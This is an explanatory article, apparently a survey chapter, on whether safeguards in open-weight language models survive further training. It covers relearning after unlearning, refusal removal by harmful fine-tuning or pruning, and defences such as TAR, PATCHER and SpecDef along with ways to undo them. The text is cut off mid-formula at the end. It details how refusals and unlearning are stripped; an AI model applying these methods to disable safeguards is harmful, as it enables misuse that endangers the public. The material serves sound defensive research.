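Even after perfect unlearning, anyone who has the missing data can teach it to the model with the same effort as teaching a similar model that never had the knowledge. Unlearning can't make relearning harder than that, because once all the knowledge is gone there is nothing left to remove. Lee and colleagues use this limit in their measure of resistance, which is 0 for ordinary unlearning and 1 for a model trained on filtered data.

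The ceiling can be much lower than the compute used for pretraining, since the model keeps its general abilities. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured this ceiling for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. This filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

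Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, where it took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations). Pretraining that model on 315 billion tokens took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, so recovery took less than half a percent as much computation. The computation needed for recovery grew with model size, from between four and five exaFLOPs for a model with 650 million weights, and might become a real obstacle in much larger models.

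Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that a fine-tuning run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the data. The cost of computing is therefore unlikely to stop a determined attacker, but the difficulty of obtaining the data might. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The protein data, by contrast, was mostly public.

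In principle, the ceiling can be as low as one training step. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues give an example with a single weight, a. The input x is 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so neither the weight nor the output contains any information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where the model is always right.

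This model meets Deeb and Roger's information-theoretic definition of removal, yet it learns immediately because the input already contains everything it needs. A language model that has learned general biology well may likewise need little training to learn a dangerous subfield. Removing the facts specific to that subfield leaves the general knowledge in place, and filtering more broadly to remove that knowledge too would make the model less useful.

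To get above the ceiling, a developer would have to make a model harder to teach hazardous knowledge than one that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success combining filtering with repeated unlearning during pretraining. They removed medical documents from the training data, then took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

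| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with repeated unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the combination took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone, and general ability barely fell. Performance on biology questions, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly more than with filtering alone. The combination's advantage grew with model size. RMU applied after pretraining added little at any size.

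The 20-fold difference is so large partly because overcoming document filtering took only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about the length of a novel. That seems too little to teach the model much medicine, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of medical papers. Even the 2.09 million tokens in the last row are only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the two largest models for longer, the versions with repeated unlearning stayed worse at medical questions than those with document filtering alone, but by the end they did as well as those with token filtering.

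Resistance above the ceiling must come from something in the weights that hinders learning, and an attacker may be able to remove that obstacle without supplying any of the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi chose the most effective learning rate and schedule for each model, but they attacked only with ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker could also switch to another open model of similar ability without the knowledge or the obstacle, and the limit would again be the amount of training needed to teach that model.

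## Can safety training be made to withstand further training?

Safety fine-tuning makes a model refuse harmful requests but leaves the underlying abilities in place, so an attacker often only needs to remove the refusals. Filtering the pretraining data does little to prevent this, because it seems to work better on facts than on tendencies such as willingness to help. The refusals themselves have to last, and in most open models a little further training removes them.

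### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights, along random directions and tested the altered model at each point on 80 harmful requests. They scaled the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a change of 0.1 moves every layer's weights by 10% of their size.

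In all four models, refusals held up near the original weights and failed abruptly farther away. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold the safety basin, and they found wider basins in larger models. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, so they thought the basin shape was unique to safety. But Chen and colleagues later found flat regions for maths, coding and general knowledge too, in other chat models.

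The scoring makes the edge of the basin hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, so nonsense would count as harmful. They report that the models still wrote fluently where refusals had failed, but that models are completely broken once the change exceeds half the length of the weights. The scoring also counted some answers as refusals because the pretrained Llama-2 model, which has no safety training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

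The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. Peng and colleagues score a basin by taking the altered models that still refuse something and averaging how far their rates of harmful answers fall below 100%. For one version of Mistral-7B, the score was 74 with the default system prompt and 21 without it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the system prompt, so protection that relies on it is easy to remove.

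Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed most refusals. After training on ten such examples, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests without a refusal phrase, up from 0.2%. For Vicuna-7B, the rate rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together, the rate stayed at 0.2%. Adding safe examples can therefore keep a careful user from removing refusals by accident, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who would leave them out.

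Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of its safety basin. That is true along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, but they measured the basin along random directions. *AsFT* (2025), which calls the basin narrow, also defines it by two random directions. By that definition, a model can be deep inside its basin and still lose its refusals after a small weight change in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

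They also suggest that a model's basin score predicts how well its refusals withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 had a higher score than Vicuna and gave harmful answers less often after the same fine-tuning, but only by one to four percentage points, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

### How few weights do refusals depend on?

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how important each weight in two Llama-2 chat models was for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that were important only for refusing.

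Removing less than 3% of the smaller model's seven billion weights made it answer nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Three of the tests have two answer options and three mostly have four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A model that scores 50% has therefore kept only about 60% of its original lead over guessing.

A second experiment separated refusals from ability more cleanly. Wei and colleagues broke each of the model's weight matrices into 4,096 simpler components and removed fewer than 100 from each matrix. In one case, the model went from refusing every ordinary harmful request to answering 71% of them, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

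Refusals and general ability share some weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing, including those that ordinary instructions also need, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The 3% figure therefore describes only the part of the refusal mechanism that can be removed without ruining the model.

An obvious defence would be to freeze the important weights. Wei and colleagues did this and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless instructions. The table shows how often the model then answered harmful requests.

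| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the weights helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the original refusal mechanism. If so, protecting particular weights won't protect the behaviour, even when the developer controls the fine-tuning. They tested only Llama-2 models, and other kinds of safety training may spread refusal across more of the network.

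### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, based on the amount of data in each stage of training. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small safety dataset D₂, and then receives a little new data. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the model's fit to the two older datasets worsens roughly in inverse proportion to their sizes:

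|D₁| × (loss of fit to D₁) ≈ |D₂| × (loss of fit to D₂)

In a made-up example where pretraining used two trillion tokens and safety training used 20 million, further training would worsen the model's fit to the safety data about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

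The proof treats the model as if it had been trained on all the datasets together, each weighted by its size. In real fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, so the formula doesn't give how fast refusals disappear. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether training is easier to reverse than to continue. They fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three stages. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later version imitated an earlier one. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so part of the difference could be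 due to earlier versions writing more predictable answers.

The second experiment trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe. Their higher starting point gave them further to fall, but wouldn't by itself make them finish lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of a small model pretrained on more data.

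These results fit the idea that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, but the later training data was unsafe. A model that learns quickly from unsafe examples would show the same fall without any pull towards pretraining, and larger models might learn faster. Training on neutral text would separate the two explanations better. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that the pull is strongest for examples where the safety-trained model's predictions differ most from the training targets.

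Hossain and colleagues later tampered with pretrained models and with versions that had received further training, including instruction training, and found no consistent pattern. If more safety training made models rebound further, the further-trained versions should have ended up more harmful than the pretrained ones. This happened with Llama 3, but the further-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful. The two groups of Llama models refused at similar rates, and the higher harmfulness scores seemed to come from better-written harmful answers. The comparison measured how harmful the models could become, not how fast they changed, so it doesn't test elasticity directly.

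### Why refusals can go while abilities stay

If refusals depend on a small change to the weights, and abilities survive many different changes, then some changes should remove the refusals but keep the abilities. Undoing safety fine-tuning is one example. If the pretrained weights are θ and safety fine-tuning adds s, the released weights are θ + s. Subtracting s restores the pretrained model, which is capable but has no safety training, and moves the weights only by the length of s. In the terms used earlier, the pretrained model lies inside the capability region but outside the safeguard region.

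Returning a model all the way to its pretrained state would weaken its ability to follow instructions, which it learns in post-training. Before any tampering, Hossain and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.31 for the pretrained Mistral-7B and 0.64 for the instruction-trained version. They think the pretrained model scored lower because it was bad at following instructions. An attacker would therefore prefer to remove the refusals and keep the instruction-following, which harmful fine-tuning seems to do easily.

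The inference also requires that the refusals and abilities can be separated. Even a small safety change could be one that the model's abilities had come to depend on. Wei and colleagues found some overlap between the two, but too little to protect the refusals. A developer could try to increase the overlap, reshape the loss so that further training fails, or train the safeguard to survive the changes an attacker is likely to make.

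### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues took the third approach with TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. TAR repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original so that the attack does less damage. They used it to protect both unlearning and refusals. The procedure has six steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. It doesn't yet need to resist tampering.
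2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy, and compute the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights.
4. Do the same for several simulated attacks and average the gradients.
5. Compute a second gradient at the original weights, for a loss that preserves the model's other abilities.
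6. Discard the copies and move the original weights to reduce both losses.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one step of the outer loop, which ran 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. The whole procedure aims to solve

min over θ of { λ₁ × average of L_safeguard(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ) }

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. The retain loss penalises bad predictions on ordinary text and changes in the model's internal activations on that text.

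TAR resembles the sharpness-aware training that Fan and colleagues used for unlearning. Their method protects against a single step of fixed length, while TAR simulates a whole fine-tuning run. TAR is meant to enlarge the safeguard region in the directions that fine-tuning moves the weights, rather than to make the safeguard tolerate random changes.

The choice of safeguard loss mattered. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to produce a very high loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible token the same probability. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at all 64 steps. For refusals, they used direct preference optimization.

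They tested the knowledge safeguards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions before the attacks and average accuracy after them. General knowledge is accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
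| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR withstood these attacks far better than RMU. But an attacker needs only one success, and six of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard raised accuracy above 50%. The strongest raised it to 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues note that TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training, and expect developers could fix such weaknesses one at a time.

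The results for refusals were much weaker. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests according to the paper's table, or 61.7% according to its text. The ordinary refusal-trained model answered 72.5%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Did TAR's resistance hold up?

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn against relying too much on current methods for making safeguards durable. Their case studies show that evaluations "can easily mislead audiences" about how durable safeguards are. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to precisely defined, thoroughly tested attacks. For TAR, such a claim would cover only fine-tuning similar to the simulated attacks.

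Later tests also raise doubts about what TAR's low scores mean. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested had resisted tampering but lost much of its fluency. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) examined this trade-off by testing 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. Each time, it multiplied the model's error rate on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology by its average accuracy on three general tests, then averaged these products over the run. A model scores high only if it keeps doing badly on the biology questions while still doing well on the general tests.

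TAR came last with 0.145, although the text of the paper gives 0.161. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. TAR's average error rate on the biology questions was 0.917, so it got about 8% right, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Its general accuracy was 14%, also worse than guessing. A model that guessed every answer would score about 0.19 overall (0.75 × 0.25), which is better than TAR's score.

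Ignorance can't explain scores so far below guessing. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which would make it look safe on the biology questions and useless on the others. Tamirisa and colleagues reported much higher general accuracy for their models, perhaps because the tests were scored differently. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters always yields a valid answer, even from a model that might fail to write one.

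Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss of ability. Before any tampering, the published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Eight points of the drop came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR did lower the worst harmfulness score they could produce, from 0.88 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

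When they applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on two other models. TAR also added no resistance in the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested. Its original results may therefore depend heavily on the model and settings, and some of its apparent resistance probably comes from the model losing ability.

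### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, but an attacker can train for much longer. Simulating longer attacks is expensive because TAR runs new ones for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces the cost by reusing each attack. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change, minimising

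α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

With α = 0.5, both conditions count equally. PATCHER then computes a new δ and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. This takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack for 15,000 steps of defence. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. TAR and PATCHER both use a gradient from the attacked weights to update the original ones, ignoring how that update would alter the attack itself. For small learning rates, the relative error in this gradient is at most about

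η × [ M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. M₁ and M₂ are bounds on the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G is a bound on the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Making the simulated attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first term still grows with the length of the real attack, so longer attacks remain harder to defend against however well the developer simulates them.

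A loss with one weight shows where the first term comes from. If the attacker's loss has curvature 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, each attack step shrinks the effect of a change in the starting weight by 1%. After 64 steps, 53% of the effect remains, but after 300, only 5%. The defender's gradient leaves out this shrinkage. In a real model, the effect shrinks more in directions with higher curvature, so the gradient can also point the wrong way.

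In the main experiments, the researchers protected Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and school maths. They repeated this with harmful data from three sources. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used only the first. The table shows how often the models then gave fully harmful answers to requests from AdvBench.

| Defence | First source | Second source | Third source |
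|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Vaccine trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its internal activations, and Booster simulates a single step of harmful training. PATCHER did much better than either when the attacker's data came from the same source as PATCHER's training data. On the third source, PATCHER beat plain safety training by less than five points, although its lead was larger on two other sets of requests. TAR did worse than plain safety training in every case. The paper doesn't explain why, but TAR's settings may not have suited such a small model.

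PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attacks lasted 50 steps and much more when they lasted 300, but the gains from longer simulations then levelled off. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The researchers suggest that larger datasets move the weights along more varied paths, so the attacks resemble the simulated ones less. This limits any defence that learns from examples of attacks, because a developer can simulate only some of the paths an attacker might take.

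PATCHER also made the model more resistant to some prompts designed to get past refusals. One automated method of writing such prompts succeeded 53.5% of the time after plain safety training and 15.0% after PATCHER. The protected model could still learn school maths from later fine-tuning, so PATCHER hadn't blocked all learning.

### Harmful but still competent

TAMPERBENCH, the toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, covers more models and kinds of attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks used harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one changed the model's activations but not its weights. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 settings for the most harmful result.

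Each answer to a harmful request received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Even when a model could lose no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, the highest harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

Without the limit, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 18% isn't far above guessing, and the model had lost most of its competence.

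An attack counts as a success only if it moves the model out of the safeguard region while keeping it inside the capability region, whose edge the 10% limit defines. The attacker therefore has more room when the model's abilities tolerate larger weight changes. Hossain and colleagues found no model in which every change that removed the refusals also lowered the score by more than 10%. On such a model, every attack would fail the test.

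The limit has two weaknesses as a measure of competence. It is relative to the model's score after the defence but before the attack, so it doesn't penalise a defence that has already ruined the model. TAR's starting score of 18% was as low as that of the ruined Qwen model. The limit also relies on one benchmark. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding usually did too, but a model could still stay within the limit after losing another ability that an attacker needs.

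Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no more resistant to tampering. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under another attack, the two Qwen models scored almost the same. Wider basins could explain why larger models remain easy to tamper with, but larger models also write more convincing answers, which by itself raises the score.

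Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models and repeated the attacks. Four hardly changed average harmfulness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, from around 40% to below 10%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, no defence, tuned or untuned, brought harmfulness below 0.82. Current safety training may therefore protect against brief, mostly harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident, but an attacker can use more harmful data and train for longer.

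## Can the weights be reshaped so that further training fails?

TAR and PATCHER mainly resist the kinds of attack their developers simulated. A developer wouldn't have to guess the attack if the model were hard to train on anything. Rosati and colleagues pursue this idea in the February 2026 paper that also contains the relearning comparison. They work out what makes fine-tuning slow, build a defence on it, and prove a limit on how hard such defences can be to undo.

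### How many steps does fine-tuning take?

Their theory has two main quantities. D is the distance from the released weights to weights that solve the new task, and L is the highest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move, which is at least the largest curvature of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within

(L × D)² / ε²

steps. Nesterov's method, a faster variant that uses momentum, brings a loss that curves upwards everywhere to within ε of its minimum within

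√(2LD² / ε) − 1

steps. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100.

The paper presents both as the number of steps an attacker needs, but its proofs show only that this many steps are enough. With a learning rate of 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. The loss can fall by at most LD²/2 in total, so the gradient's length can't stay above ε for more than (LD)²/ε² steps. It may fall below ε much sooner. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a much better rate than Nesterov's for every loss, but a given model's loss may take fewer steps.

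A loss with one weight, a, shows how large the gap can be. If the loss is ½La², one step with learning rate 1/L reaches the minimum, however large L is. With L = 10,000, a starting distance of 1 and ε = 0.1, the first bound allows ten billion steps, although one is enough.

A steep direction in the loss slows training when the model also has to move in a flatter one. Suppose the loss is ½(10,000x² + y²). A step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η. At η = 0.001, each step multiplies x by −9, so training diverges. The learning rate has to stay below 0.0002 for x to shrink. At 0.0001, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to cover 90% of the distance to zero. If the curvature in x were 1 instead, a learning rate of 1 would bring both to zero in one step.

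### Steepening the loss without changing the output

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. The first, trapping training in a bad local minimum, is impractical because such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and a little randomness lets training escape them. The second, increasing D, is difficult because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. (D is the distance to the attacker's goal, not the distance from the original model that Siddiqui and colleagues increased.) The third is to change L.

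A developer can raise L by enlarging a weight matrix, because the curvature with respect to some layers depends on the layers between them. If a network computes abcx from an input x and three weights, its slope with respect to a is bcx, which changes with c at a rate of bx, so a larger b makes the function curve more sharply. For a full matrix, the relevant sizes are its singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. In tiny three-layer networks, raising the middle layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the average largest singular value of the Hessian from 1.5 to 580.

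Enlarging a matrix would normally ruin the model. The defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), avoids this with a function-preserving rescaling like those described earlier. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number α, and adds a layer after each that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. If W is the original matrix, W′ the enlarged one and C the added layer, then

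C × W′ = W

With α = 10,000, for example, a singular value of 3 becomes 30,000, and the added layer multiplies that direction by 0.0001. The main experiments changed the top 25 singular values in each of five layers. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

Even with α at a billion, the model's scores hardly changed. MMLU rose by 0.1 points, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, didn't change. Of two other reasoning tests, WinoGrande fell by 1.0 and ARC rose by 1.0. Yet multiplying a singular value of 1 by a billion moves the weights a distance of about a billion, roughly two million times the distance at which random noise left Qwen2.5-7B unable to write code.

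The released model is still inside both the capability region and the safeguard region. SpecDef is meant to change which weights an attacker can reach from there through ordinary training.

### Does training really fail?

In most of the tests, training diverged rather than slowing down, meaning the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. The table shows the number of tested learning rates at which every run diverged. The first test was an attempt to restore biology knowledge that ELM had suppressed, and the other two involved training models on harmful answers.

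| Test | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning biology, Llama, 8 billion weights | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmful answers, Llama, 8 billion weights | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmful answers, gpt-oss, 20 billion weights | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not reported |

Three optimisers designed to handle uneven curvature also failed when the multiplier was high enough. Muon did best, but it still diverged in every run at a multiplier of 100,000.

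A multiplier too low to make training diverge can help the attacker. In the two-weight example, if the solution lies in the steep direction, extra steepness brings the model there faster, as long as training stays stable. Rosati and colleagues saw this when they added SpecDef to a model already protected by representation noising. At the lowest learning rate, representation noising alone kept harmful answers to about 10% after roughly 2,600 steps. With SpecDef added at a multiplier too low to cause divergence, harmful answers passed 60% after about 40 steps.

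The right multiplier also depends on how slowly the attacker is willing to train. SpecDef relies on language models hardly learning when the learning rate is too low, so the defender has to make training unstable at every higher rate. In tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the attacker tried to restore a painting style that a developer had removed. SpecDef with α = 10,000 hindered this at the three highest learning rates but not at the two lowest, and raising α to a million extended the protection to all five.

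### The cost of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't secure, since an attacker who recognises the added layers could cancel the change. They were more interested in whether a better-hidden version could be secure, and their main theorem is discouraging. If the largest singular value of any layer is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as deep, without changing what the model computes.

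| Depth of the model | Largest singular value if M = 10,000 | Largest singular value if M = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 2 times | 100 | about 31,600 |
| 4 times | 10 | about 178 |
| 9 times | about 2.8 | 10 |

The defender's effort is therefore largely wasted. To bring M down to a target r, an attacker needs a model k = log M / log r times as deep, so the required depth grows only with the logarithm of M. If the defender raises M from 10,000 to a billion, a factor of 100,000, an attacker who wants to bring it down to 10 needs a model 9 times as deep instead of 4.

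An experiment on a model with 360 million weights roughly matched the theorem's prediction. Without SpecDef, ten training steps removed the model's refusals. With SpecDef on all its layers, undoing the defence required a model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000, 6 times at a million and 10 times at ten million, though the weight counts given for the last case, 876 million before and 4.99 billion after, give a ratio of just under 6. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are a small burden for an attack that needs few steps. The burden was even smaller on an 8-billion-weight model with only one protected layer, where three extra layers restored normal training even when α was a billion.

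The theorem shows that making the whole model several times as deep is enough for an attacker to succeed, but not that it is necessary. Rosati and colleagues think attacks that need fewer resources are unlikely, partly because naive rescaling and rounding broke the protected model. But cancelling the layers SpecDef adds would already take fewer resources than deepening the whole model that much. A developer therefore can't conclude from the theorem that every attacker will have to use a larger model.

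Rosati and colleagues make this point more generally in their October 2026 paper. If several versions of a model compute the same function and an attacker can switch between them with little effort, a guarantee has to hold for the version that learns fastest. In one paired run with a small BERT language model, they rescaled an unlearned version without changing its output, and the steps it needed to recover fell from 280 to 25. This argument applies especially to SpecDef, because the original, easily trained model computes the same function as the protected one.

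### How broad is the limit?

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack works against any defence that slows harmful training by controlling its convergence rate. Their second theorem shows that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit in a feed-forward network, provided that the inputs have a maximum size and the activation functions have bounded slopes and curvatures. Any defence that works by raising the curvature must therefore do so through the weights, where the attacker can reverse it.

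These assumptions are reasonable for most language models, although the extension to attention and other parts of a transformer is less detailed than the proof for simple networks. The theorems control the curvature of the network's output, and the argument connects this to the curvature of the loss only while the model still fits the attacker's data badly. Close to a good fit, another part of the loss's curvature can dominate and partly offset the effect.

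The bigger qualification is that most existing defences don't work by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values of models protected by RMU, TAR, NPO and several other methods were almost the same as the original model's. This fits their suspicion that such defences rely on flatness instead, and they say their framework doesn't rule these methods out as a class. The flatness was easy to remove in experiments, but that result covers only the particular methods tested. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that lacks the knowledge in the first place, since making it easier to train doesn't supply the missing facts.

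A real guarantee would have to limit an attacker's progress at every step, for every kind of training it covers. The October paper contrasts this with its own recovery bound, which shows that certain models can relearn within a given number of steps. That bound doesn't prove that relearning is slow under other conditions.

Rosati and colleagues suggest protecting against determined attackers with methods other than training, such as hardware that checks what software is running or encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls research on mathematically verifiable security boundaries promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models.

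### What happens to harmless fine-tuning?

SpecDef blocks all training, including the kind most people download open models for. Rosati and colleagues see its main use in settings without an adversary, where it could stop someone from accidentally removing a model's refusals. But it would do this by blocking the training itself. A teacher who wanted to turn the model into a maths tutor would be unable to do so, although the model would keep its refusals.

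The protected model is also hard to use. Rounding its weights to save memory destroys it, and applying SpecDef to every layer can double its size. SpecDef may suit a developer who wants users to run a model exactly as released, but most of those users could choose another open model.

A more useful defence would make only harmful training difficult. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) attempts this by giving the loss on harmful data a large condition number, κ, which is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. For a simple linear model, the paper shows that the strength of this protection depends on the angle between the main directions in which the harmful and pretraining data vary. If both vary along the same directions, the developer can't make one much harder to learn without affecting the other. This is a serious obstacle for language models if, as Xiao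 and colleagues suggest, the dominant directions in their activations are common to many kinds of text. Rosati and colleagues have since published work on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, and they describe its guarantees as holding under specified assumptions about the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues object that a large condition number isn't enough. The usual argument for it relies on an upper bound on the remaining distance to the solution, and a bound that shrinks slowly doesn't show that training is slow. They prove a lower bound instead. With all losses measured from the minimum, and for most stable learning rates, the loss left after t steps is at least

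(1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × (starting loss) − G

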